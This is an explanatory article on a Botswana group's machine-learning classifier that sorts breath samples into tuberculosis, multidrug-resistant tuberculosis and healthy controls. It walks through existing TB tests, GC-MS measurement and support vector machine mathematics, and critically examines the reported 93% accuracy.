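# Diagnosing tuberculosis from chemicals in breath with machine learning

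## Tuberculosis, the tests in use and how a test is judged

Breath testing for tuberculosis (TB) aims to diagnose the disease from the chemicals a person exhales, without the sputum, or coughed-up mucus, that laboratories normally need. In July 2026, the Physics World news report *AI sniffs out tuberculosis in breath’s chemical signature* described a classifier, a program that sorts samples into groups, which physicists in Botswana and South Africa had trained on 87 breath samples. It told patients with TB, patients with multidrug-resistant TB and healthy volunteers apart with 93% accuracy. How good that figure is depends partly on how well existing tests perform and partly on what accuracy measures.

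### Infection, disease and drug resistance

The bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* causes tuberculosis (TB), most often in the lungs, and spreads through the air. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Tuberculosis* (2026) that the bacteria have infected about a quarter of the world's people. In most of them the infection stays latent, meaning the bacteria survive in the body but the person feels well and does not pass them on. About 5–10% of infected people eventually develop active TB, in which the bacteria multiply and attack the organs. The usual signs are a long-lasting cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss, but some people with active TB have no symptoms and can still infect others. According to WHO's *Tuberculosis* (2025), without proper treatment about two thirds of people with active TB die. Most recover with a course of four antibiotics, which usually lasts six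 months.

Some strains resist those drugs. WHO defines multidrug-resistant TB (MDR-TB) as disease caused by bacteria that resist both rifampicin and isoniazid, the two strongest standard medicines. Patients with MDR-TB need other drugs, which tend to cost more and have more side effects. MDR-TB is a form of active TB, but the Botswana study uses "active TB" only for disease not known to be multidrug-resistant.

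WHO released its newest TB figures on 12 November 2026. An estimated 10.6 million people developed TB in 2025 and 1.13 million died of it, and TB remains the leading cause of death from a single infectious agent (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). Deaths have fallen by 35% since 2015. New cases per 100,000 people fell by only 14% over that decade, against a target of 50% (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*).

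Other numbers in the same WHO report matter more for test design. Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million new patients in 2025, about 2.2 million fewer than the estimated number who fell ill. The gap includes people who were never diagnosed and people whose diagnosis was not reported. Only 59% of the newly diagnosed had a WHO-recommended rapid test as their first test. An estimated 370,000 people developed TB resistant to rifampicin, a category that includes all MDR-TB, and just 42% of that number started treatment for it.

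### Looking for the bacterium in sputum

The oldest test still in wide use is the sputum smear. A technician spreads sputum on a glass slide, stains it and looks for the bacteria under a microscope. With the common Ziehl–Neelsen stain, they show up red against blue. The method is quick and cheap, but it only works if the sputum contains many bacteria. Maciejak-Jastrzębska, Sygitowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Tuberculosis Today*, give a minimum of 10,000 to 100,000 per millilitre and a detection rate of 22% to 80% of patients. People with HIV often have few bacteria in their sputum, and a 2026 review, *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*, gives an average detection rate of 43% for them. The smear also cannot distinguish *M. tuberculosis* from its harmless or less harmful relatives, or a drug-resistant strain from an ordinary one.

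Culture is far more sensitive, needing only 100 to 1,000 bacteria per millilitre of sputum. The laboratory puts sputum in or on a nutrient medium and waits for the bacteria to grow. Technicians can then expose the bacteria to each drug to see which drugs work. For these reasons, researchers treat culture as the gold standard against which they check other tests. But culture is slow because a TB bacterium divides only once every 12 to 24 hours. A result takes 7 to 14 days in liquid medium and two to six weeks or more on solid medium. Culture also requires a high-containment laboratory, which few clinics have nearby.

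Sputum culture, the gold standard, also misses some people who have TB. Maciejak-Jastrzębska and colleagues put its sensitivity at 65–80%, which implies that many patients diagnosed on other evidence, such as X-rays and symptoms, never have a positive culture. Any study that judges a new test against culture will record a false positive when the test correctly identifies one of these patients.

Rapid molecular tests look for the bacterium's DNA. The best known runs on GeneXpert, a machine from the American company Cepheid. An operator loads treated sputum into a cartridge. The machine extracts the DNA, copies stretches found only in TB bacteria until there is enough to detect, and checks one gene, *rpoB*, for mutations that make the bacteria resistant to rifampicin. The result is ready within two hours. The original cartridge, Xpert MTB/RIF, can detect TB down to about 131 bacteria per millilitre.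 *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra Ct Value* reports a detection limit of 16 per millilitre for its successor, Xpert Ultra.

Dorman, Schumacher and colleagues (2018), in *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for detection of Mycobacterium tuberculosis and rifampicin resistance*, ran both cartridges on the same sputum from adults with symptoms in eight countries and compared the results with culture. Of 462 people with a positive culture, Ultra found 88% and the older Xpert 83%. Among the 137 of them whose smear was negative, the figures dropped to 63% and 46%. Maciejak-Jastrzębska and colleagues credit Xpert with more than 80% in smear-negative patients, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Dorman and colleagues quote an earlier pooled estimate of 67% from 27 studies. The number evidently depends on who is in the study, but the patients Xpert misses are mostly those with few bacteria.

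Ultra was more sensitive than Xpert but gave more false positives, flagging 4% of people whose cultures were negative, compared with 2% for Xpert. *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for Tuberculosis Testing in Children* attributes much of the difference to leftover DNA or dead bacteria from an earlier, treated bout of TB. Xpert also checks for resistance only to rifampicin, so a doctor must order a further test for isoniazid resistance to find out whether a patient has MDR-TB in the strict sense. The machine needs steady electricity and a supply of fairly expensive cartridges.

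### People who cannot give a sample

All of this assumes that the patient can produce sputum. Children under five usually swallow what comes up from their lungs, and they cannot cough hard enough to bring it out. Gaeddert, Habbes and colleagues (2025), in *Sputum scarcity and respiratory sample availability among children with presumptive tuberculosis*, pooled studies from countries with a high burden of TB and found that about 4% of under-fives produced sputum by coughing. That figure is rough, because staff did not routinely ask children that young to try. In studies where staff asked for one or two samples on the spot, about 38% of children aged 5 to 15 could not produce a sample.

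When a child has trouble coughing up mucus, staff can collect it in two ways. They can have the child inhale a salt-water mist that loosens the mucus, and suction the airway if coughing still fails, which leaves only about 3% of children without a sample. Or they can pass a tube through the nose into the stomach and draw up swallowed mucus, which almost always works. But the stomach procedure requires an overnight fast and usually a hospital bed, and the mist requires equipment and protection against infectious droplets. Of the 36 studies in the review, 28 took place in large referral hospitals. A rural clinic mostly has to rely on whatever a child can cough up during the visit.

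Even a good sample from a child with TB may test negative, because children with the disease tend to carry few bacteria. *Applications and prospects of artificial intelligence in the auxiliary diagnosis*, a 2026 review of childhood lung TB, reports that smear finds fewer than 15% of cases, culture 20–46% and Xpert 51–66%. Adults can have the same two problems. Early in the disease the cough is often dry, and in people with weakened immune systems the bacteria may reach the sputum only now and then. *Circulating MicroRNAs in Lung Cancer and Pulmonary Tuberculosis* therefore warns that a negative sputum test does not rule out TB.

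### What TB might change in the breath

Much of the appeal of a breath test is that anyone can give a sample, even a two-year-old. Exhaled air contains thousands of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), carbon-based molecules that evaporate easily. Some form in the lungs and airways, while others travel there in the blood and pass into the air. In *Advanced Technologies for the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis Using Exhaled Breath Samples*, Adão‐Araújo, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) describe two ways in which TB could alter this mixture. The bacteria may release by-products of their metabolism directly into the lung. The infection also causes inflammation, which changes the chemistry of the patient's own cells so that they give off different compounds or different amounts of the usual ones.

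Which route dominates matters a good deal for a test. A molecule that only TB bacteria make would be strong evidence of TB, but it might be faint in patients with few bacteria, whom sputum tests already miss. Signs of inflammation might be easier to detect in these patients. But pneumonia and many other illnesses also inflame the lungs, so a pattern that separates the sick from the healthy may not help distinguish TB from other causes of cough.

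### Scoring a test

Suppose that 100 people with a cough come to a clinic. Culture shows that 20 of them have TB and 80 do not. A new test gives these results:

| | Has TB | Does not have TB | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test flags the person | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Test clears the person | 6 | 76 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, here 90 of 100 (14 plus 76), or 90%.

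This test misses nearly a third of the patients despite its 90% accuracy. Accuracy also depends heavily on what share of the people tested have the disease. Declaring all 100 people healthy would be 80% accurate but find none of the patients. The 93% from Botswana is also an accuracy figure, but for three groups instead of two, and only the full table shows which mistakes make up the other 7%.

Many tests give a score, and a person counts as positive if their score is above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more people who have TB but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank people, without fixing a cut-off. If every person with TB is paired with every person without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the person with TB has the higher score. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, so if the person with TB scores higher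 in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.9. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and flipping a coin gives 0.5. Even when the AUC is high, a clinic cannot tell from it how many patients the test will miss at the cut-off the clinic uses.

A machine-learning program can also fit the quirks of the samples it was trained on, and so look excellent when tested on those same samples. Researchers usually guard against this with cross-validation. They split the 100 people into, say, five groups of 20, train the program on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. Each person's result then comes from a model that was not trained on their sample. But all 100 people came from the same clinic and probably breathed into the same equipment, so cross-validation cannot reveal whether the model depends on something peculiar to that place. External validation can, because researchers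 test the finished model, unchanged, on people whose samples were not used to build it, preferably somewhere else.

### Screening, triage and confirmation

Whether 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity are good enough depends on what the test is used for. Screening means looking for disease among people who have not come in feeling ill, as when a health service offers chest X-rays to a whole district. Few of these people have TB. If 10,000 of them took the invented test and 1% were ill, it would find 70 of the 100 patients and also flag 495 of the 9,900 others. Only about one in eight people who tested positive would have TB, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the clinic.

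In triage, people who already have symptoms or another reason to suspect TB take a cheap, fast test that decides who goes on to a better one. In the clinic above, this would cut the number of people needing an Xpert cartridge from 100 to 18, but it would miss six people with TB, so a triage test needs sensitivity above all. Adão‐Araújo and colleagues classify all 19 breath studies in their review as aimed at screening rather than confirmation. Since they selected studies of patients with symptoms and suspected TB, much of what they call screening is triage as defined here.

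A confirmatory test must be reliable enough to justify treatment. Specificity is the main concern because a false positive can put a healthy person on months of antibiotics. Culture and Xpert are the confirmatory tests used today. Skin and blood tests for latent infection instead help doctors decide who should get preventive treatment. For MDR-TB, WHO guidelines require proof of the bacteria plus a molecular or culture test for drug resistance. Distinguishing MDR-TB from other TB is therefore a confirmatory task, and under current rules a breath test could at most help decide whose sputum to test first.

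## The Botswana study, from breath sample to classification

George Chimowa, a physicist at the Botswana International University of Science and Technology in Palapye, leads the group that built the classifier. The group's paper, with Atlang Mpolokang as first author, appeared in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. Physics World reports the size of the data set, the four algorithms the group compared and the accuracy of the best one. It does not report how many people provided samples, how the researchers split the data for training and testing, or the results for each group of participants.

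In February 2025, Mpolokang, Setlhare and colleagues published *New volatile organic compounds from the exhaled breath of active tuberculosis patients*, which describes how the group collects and measures breath and reports the chemicals they found in patients and controls. The sampling steps and instrument settings below come from that earlier paper, and the group may have changed some of them for the newer study.

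### Who gave the samples

The 2025 study included 41 people: 12 with active TB, 11 with MDR-TB and 18 controls. They gave 80 breath samples over three consecutive days, about two each. The active TB patients were outpatients at clinics in Palapye and nearby Serowe, diagnosed by sputum culture, GeneXpert or both. The MDR-TB patients were in hospital isolation wards in Gaborone and Francistown. They were diagnosed by GeneXpert alone, which detects resistance only to rifampicin, so some of them may have had bacteria that isoniazid would still kill. The controls had no symptoms, but nobody tested them for TB. The groups therefore differed in where they slept, ate and gave their samples, as well as in their disease.

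The 2026 data probably overlap with the 2025 data. Mpolokang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were still using their data for unpublished work, and the 2026 dataset has 87 samples, only seven more than the earlier 80. If each person again gave about two samples, the 87 samples would come from around 45 people.

### From one breath to a spectrum

Participants gave their samples early in the morning, before they had eaten or taken medicine, because food and medicine can add compounds to the breath. They lightly pinched their noses and blew through a mouthpiece into a bag made of Tedlar, a plastic film that laboratories use to store gases. The bag held half a litre, about one ordinary breath. It also caught the first 150 millilitres or so of the breath, which come from the mouth, throat and windpipe, where very little passes between blood and air. The researchers kept the bags cold on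 the way to the laboratory to slow the breakdown of the compounds, and analysed the samples the same day.

Most VOCs in breath are too dilute to measure directly, so the researchers put a coated fibre, 2 cm long, into the bag for several minutes. Molecules from the air collect on the coating at a much higher concentration. This technique is called solid-phase micro-extraction. The coating takes up some compounds more readily than others, and the amount depends on how long the fibre stays in the bag, so the final signal for a compound is only a rough guide to how much of it the patient exhaled.

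The next instrument combines gas chromatography with mass spectrometry (GC-MS). The chromatograph separates the compounds by how long each takes to pass through a column, which is called its retention time. An operator inserts the fibre into a hot inlet, where the heat drives the molecules off, and helium carries them into the column. The column is a silica tube 30 metres long and a quarter of a millimetre wide, coiled inside an oven, with a very thin film on its inner wall. Each molecule moves back and forth between the film and the gas, and it travels forward only while it is in the gas. Small, volatile molecules spend most of their time in the gas and come out early. Heavier ones stay in the film until the oven is hot enough to drive them out.

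In the 2025 study, the oven stayed at 35 °C for 5 minutes, warmed by 5 °C a minute to 250 °C, and held that temperature for 2 minutes, so one run lasted 50 minutes. Without the slow warming, the light compounds would quickly pass through together and the heavy ones would take hours.

As the compounds leave the column, the mass spectrometer hits them with a beam of 70-electronvolt electrons. That is many times the energy needed to break a chemical bond, and the molecules split into electrically charged fragments. A given compound breaks in much the same way every time. The instrument sorts the fragments by mass-to-charge ratio, which for most of them equals their mass, and records how many there are of each. The resulting bar chart is the compound's mass spectrum.

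To identify a compound, a laboratory needs both the time it leaves the column and the masses of its fragments. Decane and tridecane, which Physics World lists among the compounds linked to TB, both break into fragments with masses of 43, 57, 71 and 85, so their spectra look much alike. But tridecane, a chain of 13 carbon atoms, stays in the film longer than decane, a chain of 10, and leaves the column minutes later. Other pairs of compounds leave at the same time but have quite different fragments.

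The 2025 team named the compounds using software that separates overlapping signals and compares each spectrum with a reference library. They accepted a name if the match scored at least 80 out of 100. For tridecane, they also ran a pure sample through the same instrument. It came out at about the same time as the peak in the patients' breath, which is stronger evidence than a library match alone.

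### How 87 samples became a table

The mass spectrometer made 1.2 scans a second, so a 50-minute run produced about 3,600 scans, each covering masses from 25 to 350. If the instrument stores one value per whole-number mass, one breath sample yields nearly 1.2 million values. Adding up the signals at all masses in each scan gives a chromatogram, a single curve that rises to a peak whenever a compound leaves the column.

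A classifier needs the same list of numbers for every sample, in the same order. Mpolokang and colleagues found about 825 compounds in an average sample, but different samples contained different ones. They removed contaminants that also appeared in blank runs without breath, and compounds known to come from Tedlar bags, such as phenol and acetic acid. That left 1,397 features across all samples. Each feature corresponds to a peak at a particular retention time, and its value reflects how strong that peak is in a given sample.

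The 2026 table has 1,867 features, which Physics World calls "spectral features" without defining the term. They may be peaks, as before, or the height of the curve at regular intervals, which over a 50-minute run would mean one value every 1.6 seconds. The choice matters because retention times drift a little from run to run. With regular intervals, a drift of two seconds moves a compound into the neighbouring column, and the classifier then treats it as a different feature.

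In either case the result is a table with 87 rows, one per sample, and 1,867 columns, one per feature. Each row is also labeled as control, active TB or MDR-TB. The table has about 21 times as many features as samples, whereas most medical datasets have many more patients than measurements per patient.

### Why the group kept almost everything

Before training a model on such a table, researchers normally smooth the curves, subtract the background signal, drop weak peaks and often compress what remains. According to Physics World, the Botswana group fed its features directly into the algorithms because filtering can erase faint compounds that carry diagnostic information. This concern is reasonable, especially for patients with few bacteria.

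Other researchers with equally small data sets have compressed their data. *Exploring Machine Learning Algorithms for Infection Detection Using GC-IMS Data* (2024) describes a preliminary study of 76 breath samples. The instrument separated compounds first in a chromatography column and then by how fast their ions drifted through a gas, producing nearly 13 million values per sample. The team reduced these to between 84 and 304 features with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with fewer combinations of them that capture most of the variation between samples. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard a signal that separates the sick from the healthy if that signal accounts for little of the total variation.

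Chimowa's group had recently taken the same approach much further. In *Determination of lung cancer exhaled breath biomarkers using machine learning*, Setlhare, Mpolokang and colleagues (2025) compared the breath of people with lung cancer, people with TB and controls without symptoms. They used statistics to remove compounds that other differences between the groups could explain, and kept only ten. The best model they tried correctly classified 80% of samples when separating lung cancer from controls, and 88% when separating lung cancer from TB.

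Within about a year, the group went from using ten features to using 1,867. Accuracy is higher in the newer study, but the two studies separate different groups, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better. A fair test would train the same algorithm on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same 87 samples. A drawback of keeping every feature is that the table contains faint traces of food, ward air and plastic as well as disease, and the measurements don't identify the source of each trace.

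### Trees, forests and neighbours

All four algorithms in the study are supervised, meaning they learn from samples with known labels and then assign labels to new ones. An invented example with four samples can show how they differ. Each sample has two features, which are the signals at two retention times, in arbitrary units. The controls are at (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the patients are at (4, 3) and (5, 4).

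A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. Here, it is enough to ask whether the first signal is above 3. On the real table, the algorithm tries every feature and every possible cut-off, keeps the question that sorts the samples best, and repeats the search within each branch. A doctor can read the finished tree and see how it classifies a sample. But among 1,867 features, some will sort a few dozen samples well by chance, and swapping a handful of samples can produce a completely different tree.

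A random forest reduces that problem by growing hundreds of trees and combining their votes. Each tree trains on a random draw of the samples, and at each question the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. A common choice is the square root of the total, which would be about 43 here. Trees that rely on features that match the diagnosis only by chance make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in the vote.

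The k-nearest neighbours algorithm trains only by storing the samples. It gives a new sample the most common label among the k stored samples closest to it. For a new sample at (3, 3) and k = 3, the nearest neighbours are the patient at (4, 3), which is 1 unit away, and the patient at (5, 4) and the control at (2, 1), which are each 2.24 units away. Two of the three are patients, so the algorithm labels the new sample a patient.

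Classifying samples by the distance between them works well with two features but often works badly with 1,867. Suppose that ten features differ by 3 units between patients and controls, while the other 1,857 vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. The ten useful features add 90 to the squared distance between a patient and a control. The rest add about 3,700 to the squared distance between any two samples, and chance variation shifts that sum by about 120 in either direction. Because this shift is larger than 90, a patient's nearest neighbour may easily be a control. Physics World gives a similar reason for the group's preference for another method: distance-based models tend to fit experimental noise as if it were a signal.

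### The support vector machine

That method, the support vector machine (SVM), separates two groups with a boundary and places it so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. In a linear SVM the boundary is flat. With two features it is a straight line and with three it is a plane. With 1,867 features nobody can picture it, and mathematicians call it a hyperplane, but the equation is always

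w·x + b = 0

Here x is the list of a sample's features and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The expression w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The number b shifts the boundary without turning it. The program classifies a sample as a patient's if the score w·x + b is positive and as a control's if it is negative.

Many lines separate the four samples in the example, including the vertical line at 3 that the decision tree used. The SVM uses the line with the widest empty strip around it. New samples will differ from the old ones, and the widest strip leaves the most room for them to vary without ending up on the wrong side.

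Finding that line requires a formula for the width of the strip. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number rescales every score but doesn't move the line, so the scale is arbitrary. By convention, the nearest patient scores +1 and the nearest control scores −1. A sample's distance from the line is the absolute value of its score divided by ||w||, the length of w, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The nearest sample on each side is therefore 1/||w|| from the line, and the strip, called the margin, is 2/||w|| wide.

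A wide margin thus means small weights. If y is +1 for a patient and −1 for a control, the algorithm has to

minimise ½||w||², with y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every sample.

The condition requires every sample to be on its class's side of the boundary and outside the strip. For the four samples, the solution is w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2.5, so the boundary is the line where the two signals add up to 5.

| Sample | Features | Score w·x + b |
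|---|---|---:|
| Control | (1, 1) | 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5 |
| Control | (2, 1) | 1.0 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.0 |
| Patient | (4, 3) | 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 = +1.0 |
| Patient | (5, 4) | 2.5 + 2.0 − 2.5 = +2.0 |

The length of w is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.707, so the margin is 2/0.707 = 2.83. The control at (2, 1) and the patient at (4, 3) are also 2.83 apart. A strip separating the groups can't be wider than the distance between any control and any patient, so this line has the widest possible margin. The new sample at (3, 3) scores 1.5 + 1.5 − 2.5 = +0.5. The SVM labels it a patient, as the nearest-neighbour method did, although it lies inside the strip.

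Only the two samples at the edges of the strip determine the line, so deleting the other control and the other patient would not move it. These two samples are the support vectors that give the method its name. The weights, (0.5, 0.5), are a quarter of one support vector, (4, 3), minus a quarter of the other, (2, 1).

#### When the groups overlap

Real groups are rarely so clearly separated. Suppose a fifth sample, from a patient with faint signals, falls at (3, 1), close to the controls. A vertical line at 2.5 can still separate the groups, but its margin is only 1 unit wide. Adding one unusual patient would rotate the boundary and shrink the margin by almost two thirds.

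The soft-margin SVM, the version in general use, allows violations and charges for them. It has to

minimise ½||w||² + C × (sum of penalties).

A sample's penalty is zero if it is on the right side and outside the strip. Otherwise it is 1 − y(w·x + b), which grows the further the sample strays. The penalties are multiplied by C, a number the researcher chooses, and added to a term for the size of the weights. The algorithm picks the line with the lowest total. With the original line, the patient at (3, 1) scores −0.5, so the SVM would classify this patient as healthy, and the penalty is 1.5. The total is 0.25 + 1.5C. The vertical line has no penalties, but its weights are (2, 0), which gives a total of 2. If C is 1, the original line has the lower total, at 1.75. If C is 10, its total rises to 15.25 and the algorithm prefers the vertical line. The same trade-off applies when the algorithm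 compares all possible lines, so raising C makes it fit the boundary more closely to odd samples that it would ignore at a low C.

Researchers usually set C by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best results on samples held back from training. If they then measure accuracy on those same samples, the figure they report will be too high.

#### What the margin does with 1,867 features

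When a table has far more features than samples, some hyperplane almost always separates the groups perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled at random. Accuracy on the training samples therefore can't determine which of the many perfect boundaries to use. A linear SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, which keeps the weights small. No single feature can then change the score very much, so the classifier relies on many features together and is less affected by a chance pattern in any one of them. This is a good reason to try a linear SVM on a table this wide.

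A different explanation, from Physics World, confuses samples with features. Physics World says the method "completely isolates" the classifier from the noise in the other features because the boundary depends only on the support vectors. Support vectors are whole samples, each with all 1,867 of its values, including the noisy ones, and the weights are a combination of them. In the small example, the SVM ignored half the samples but used both features of the ones it kept. With 87 samples and 1,867 features, most samples often become support vectors, so the algorithm can ignore only a few.

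The SVM also works against the group's plan to preserve faint compounds unless the researchers first put all features on a common scale. In the 2025 data, 4-methyloctane had an average peak area of about 1.6 million in TB patients. A compound with an area of 1,600 would need a weight a thousand times larger to affect the score equally. Because the SVM minimises squared weights, that weight would count a million times as much, so the algorithm would mostly leave the faint compound out. Many researchers routinely solve this problem by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, but Physics World does not mention whether the group did. In the 2025 study, two combinations of features accounted for 90% of the variation among 1,397 features, which suggests that a few strong peaks dominated the unscaled numbers.

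### From two groups to three

An SVM boundary has only two sides, so researchers have to combine several boundaries to separate three groups. One way is to train a classifier for each group (controls, active TB and MDR-TB) that separates it from the other two. Each classifier then scores a new sample, and the sample is assigned to the group with the highest score. For example, a sample that scores −1.2 for control, +0.3 for active TB and +0.8 for MDR-TB is classified as MDR-TB.

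The other common way is to train a classifier for each pair of groups and combine their votes. Three groups make three pairs, so this too requires three boundaries, but each uses only the samples from its two groups. If the 2026 groups had the same proportions as the 2025 ones, the boundary between active TB and MDR-TB would use about 49 of the 87 samples. The vote can also end in a three-way tie, which the program needs a rule to break.

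Physics World does not specify which scheme the group used. Either scheme produces a model with three lists of 1,867 weights and three values of b, a total of 5,604 numbers derived from 87 breath samples.

### What 93% means here

The linear SVM assigned 93% of samples to the correct group and beat the decision tree, the random forest and k-nearest neighbours. Physics World gives no scores for those three, so the size of the SVM's lead is unclear.

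If each of the 87 samples was tested once, as in cross-validation, 93% means 81 correct and six wrong. If the group instead set aside about 30% of the samples for one final test, it means 25 of 27 correct. Either way, the SVM did far better than a program that called every sample a control, which would be right about 44% of the time at the 2025 proportions.

Which samples the program got wrong matters more than how many. Six errors would give 93% accuracy in each of the following cases, which again assume the proportions of 2025, with about 49 samples from patients and 38 from controls. If all six errors were patients whom the program called healthy, its sensitivity for TB of any kind would be 88%. If all six were healthy people whom it called ill, sensitivity would be 100% but specificity only 84%. If all six were confusions between active TB and MDR-TB, the program would have separated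 the sick from the healthy perfectly.

When Mpolokang and colleagues plotted their samples with PCA in the 2025 study, the active TB patients formed their own cluster. Some of the MDR-TB patients overlapped with the controls, and a few overlapped with the other TB patients. If the same pattern holds in the newer data, the errors would include MDR-TB patients misclassified as healthy, which is the most dangerous error possible with this test. However, the plot showed only two combinations of features, and the SVM may have separated the groups using others.

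### The window from 10 to 30 minutes

According to Physics World, the most useful compounds left the column between 10 and 30 minutes into the run, so future instruments could measure only this window. These compounds were medium-sized and large molecules, including decane, tridecane and o-cymene, a ring-shaped hydrocarbon.

Under the 2025 oven programme, the temperature stays at 35 °C for 5 minutes and then rises by 5 °C per minute, reaching 60 °C at minute 10 and 160 °C at minute 30. All three compounds boil at higher temperatures than these (decane, for example, at 174 °C), but they still move along the column because some of each compound evaporates from the film well below its boiling point and the helium carries the vapour forward. If the 2026 study used another programme, the same minutes would correspond to other temperatures and perhaps to other compounds. Another laboratory therefore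 could not just copy the window from 10 to 30 minutes, and would have to run known compounds through its own column to see when they come out.

Twenty minutes is also a fairly large part of a 50-minute run, so the window would contain about 750 of the 1,867 features if they were spread evenly. Physics World describes the compounds in it as both highly variable and highly diagnostic, but a compound can vary widely between people because of what they ate the night before without being useful for diagnosing TB. The researchers could check the claim by training the SVM twice more, once on the features inside the window and once on those outside it. If the window holds most of the diagnostic information, accuracy should stay near 93% with the features inside it and drop sharply with those outside. Physics World does not report such a test.

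### How much time the window would save

The useful compounds take at least 10 minutes to reach the detector, so a laboratory can shorten the run only by ending it early. Stopping at minute 30 instead of minute 50 would cut instrument time by 40%, which would reduce the total for all 87 samples from 72.5 hours to 43.5.

In practice the saving would be smaller. At minute 30 the heavier compounds are still in the column, and if the operator stops there, they come out in later runs as false peaks in other people's samples. Operators usually prevent this by briefly heating the column to drive the compounds out, but the oven must then cool back to 35 °C before the next run. Suppose that heating and cooling take 15 minutes after a short run, and that cooling alone takes 10 minutes after a full one. One machine could then analyse ten samples in an eight-hour day instead of eight.

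According to Physics World, the narrower window should also shorten data processing. But once the SVM is trained, classifying a sample takes only a few thousand multiplications and additions, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. Using an algorithm saves more time than narrowing the window, because an expert no longer has to sift through hundreds of overlapping peaks by hand.

A "rapid" result therefore means a same-day result. The patient gives a sample in the morning, someone takes the bag to the laboratory, the fibre collects compounds for several minutes, and the instrument takes 30 to 50 minutes to analyse them. That is much faster than culture and about as fast as GeneXpert, but a GeneXpert machine can be kept in the clinic. A GC-MS instrument needs helium, a vacuum pump and a trained operator, so most clinics would have to send their bags elsewhere, and the journey could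 easily take longer than the analysis.

The bedside test envisaged in Physics World would need different hardware. Mpolokang and colleagues' long-term goal is an electronic nose, a small device with gas sensors that respond to the compounds identified in the laboratory. Such a device has no column, so it can't measure retention times or produce any of the 1,867 features. The researchers would have to collect new breath samples with it and train a new classifier on the sensor readings.

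## How far the 93% figure can be trusted

A classifier could score 93% on 87 breath samples by recognising tuberculosis, but it could also do so by chance on a small test set, because the same people appeared in training and testing, or because the groups being compared breathed different air. The doubts about the hospitals, the number of people and the handling of the bags are based on the 2025 study by Mpolokang and colleagues. They apply to the 2026 result only if the researchers kept the same protocol and reused many of the same samples, which is likely but unconfirmed.

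### A perfect fit is easy with 1,867 features

With two features, each sample can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A straight line can separate any three points into patients and controls, whichever of them are the patients, unless the three lie in a row. But no straight line can separate four points if the patients are at two opposite corners of a square and the controls are at the other two. A third feature usually makes the groups separable, because it lifts some of the points off the paper and a flat surface can then pass between the groups.

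In general, a flat boundary can split n points in every possible way once there are n − 1 features, barring rare coincidences. For 87 samples that means 86 features. To separate the samples perfectly, it is enough to find weights w and a number b such that

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, 2, …, 87

where xᵢ is the list of features of sample i, and yᵢ is +1 for a patient and −1 for a control. That makes 87 equations with 1,868 unknowns (1,867 weights and b). A system with so many spare unknowns has solutions unless some equations contradict each other, as they would if a patient and a control had exactly the same readings. Random variation between breath samples makes that practically impossible. Nothing in the argument depends on what the labels mean, so it works just as well if yᵢ comes from tossing a coin.

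Even 43 features would be enough to perfectly fit slightly more than half of all the ways to divide 87 samples into two groups. A perfect score on the training samples is therefore no evidence that a model can detect tuberculosis, which has to be tested on samples kept out of training.

Physics World does not specify which kind of accuracy the 93% is, but a score below 100%, with one algorithm ahead of the others, looks like the result of a test on held-out samples. With a table this wide, a linear SVM would normally score 100% on its own training samples unless the researchers set C very low, and a fully grown decision tree would also score 100%.

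Accuracy on held-out samples can still be misleading if the researchers used those samples earlier. Suppose someone fills a table of this size with random numbers, picks the ten features that best match the labels of all 87 samples, and only then cross-validates on those ten. With two equal groups, the accuracy would typically exceed 80%, because they used the test samples to choose the features. The Botswana group avoided this error by keeping every feature.

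Reporting the best of four algorithms introduces a smaller bias. If all four had a true accuracy of 88% and made independent errors on 87 samples, the highest score would average nearly 92%. The real algorithms were tested on the same samples, so their errors overlap and picking the best one inflates the accuracy less.

Having many more features than people also affects the search for individual compounds. In 2025 the group reported o-cymene as a new marker of TB after finding it in three of 12 patients with active TB, three of 11 with MDR-TB and none of the 18 controls. Mpolokang and colleagues add the two percentages, 25% and 27%, to get a prevalence of 52%, but the compound was found in six of the 23 patients, which is 26%. If a compound turns up in six of 41 people at random, the chance that all six are patients is about 2%. The group had 1,397 features, so if each occurred in six random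 people, about 30 would appear only in patients.

The group's proposed marker for MDR-TB, benzene-1-methyl-4-(1-propynyl), occurred in five of the 11 MDR-TB patients and in nobody else. By the same calculation, any one compound has a 0.06% probability of showing this pattern by chance, so about one of the 1,397 compounds would be expected to show it. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the other six compounds on the group's list, because earlier TB studies had already reported them.

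### Whether support vectors keep out the noise

The claim in Physics World that support vectors isolate the classifier from noise can be true only if the SVM relies on just a few samples. It probably relies on most of them, because the table has so many columns relative to its rows.

If all 1,867 features were pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplying a sample by itself, feature by feature, and adding up the products would give about 1,867. Doing the same with two different samples would give only about 43 in either direction, because positive and negative products largely cancel. The samples would have almost nothing in common, so the weights that classify one correctly would have little effect on how any other is classified.

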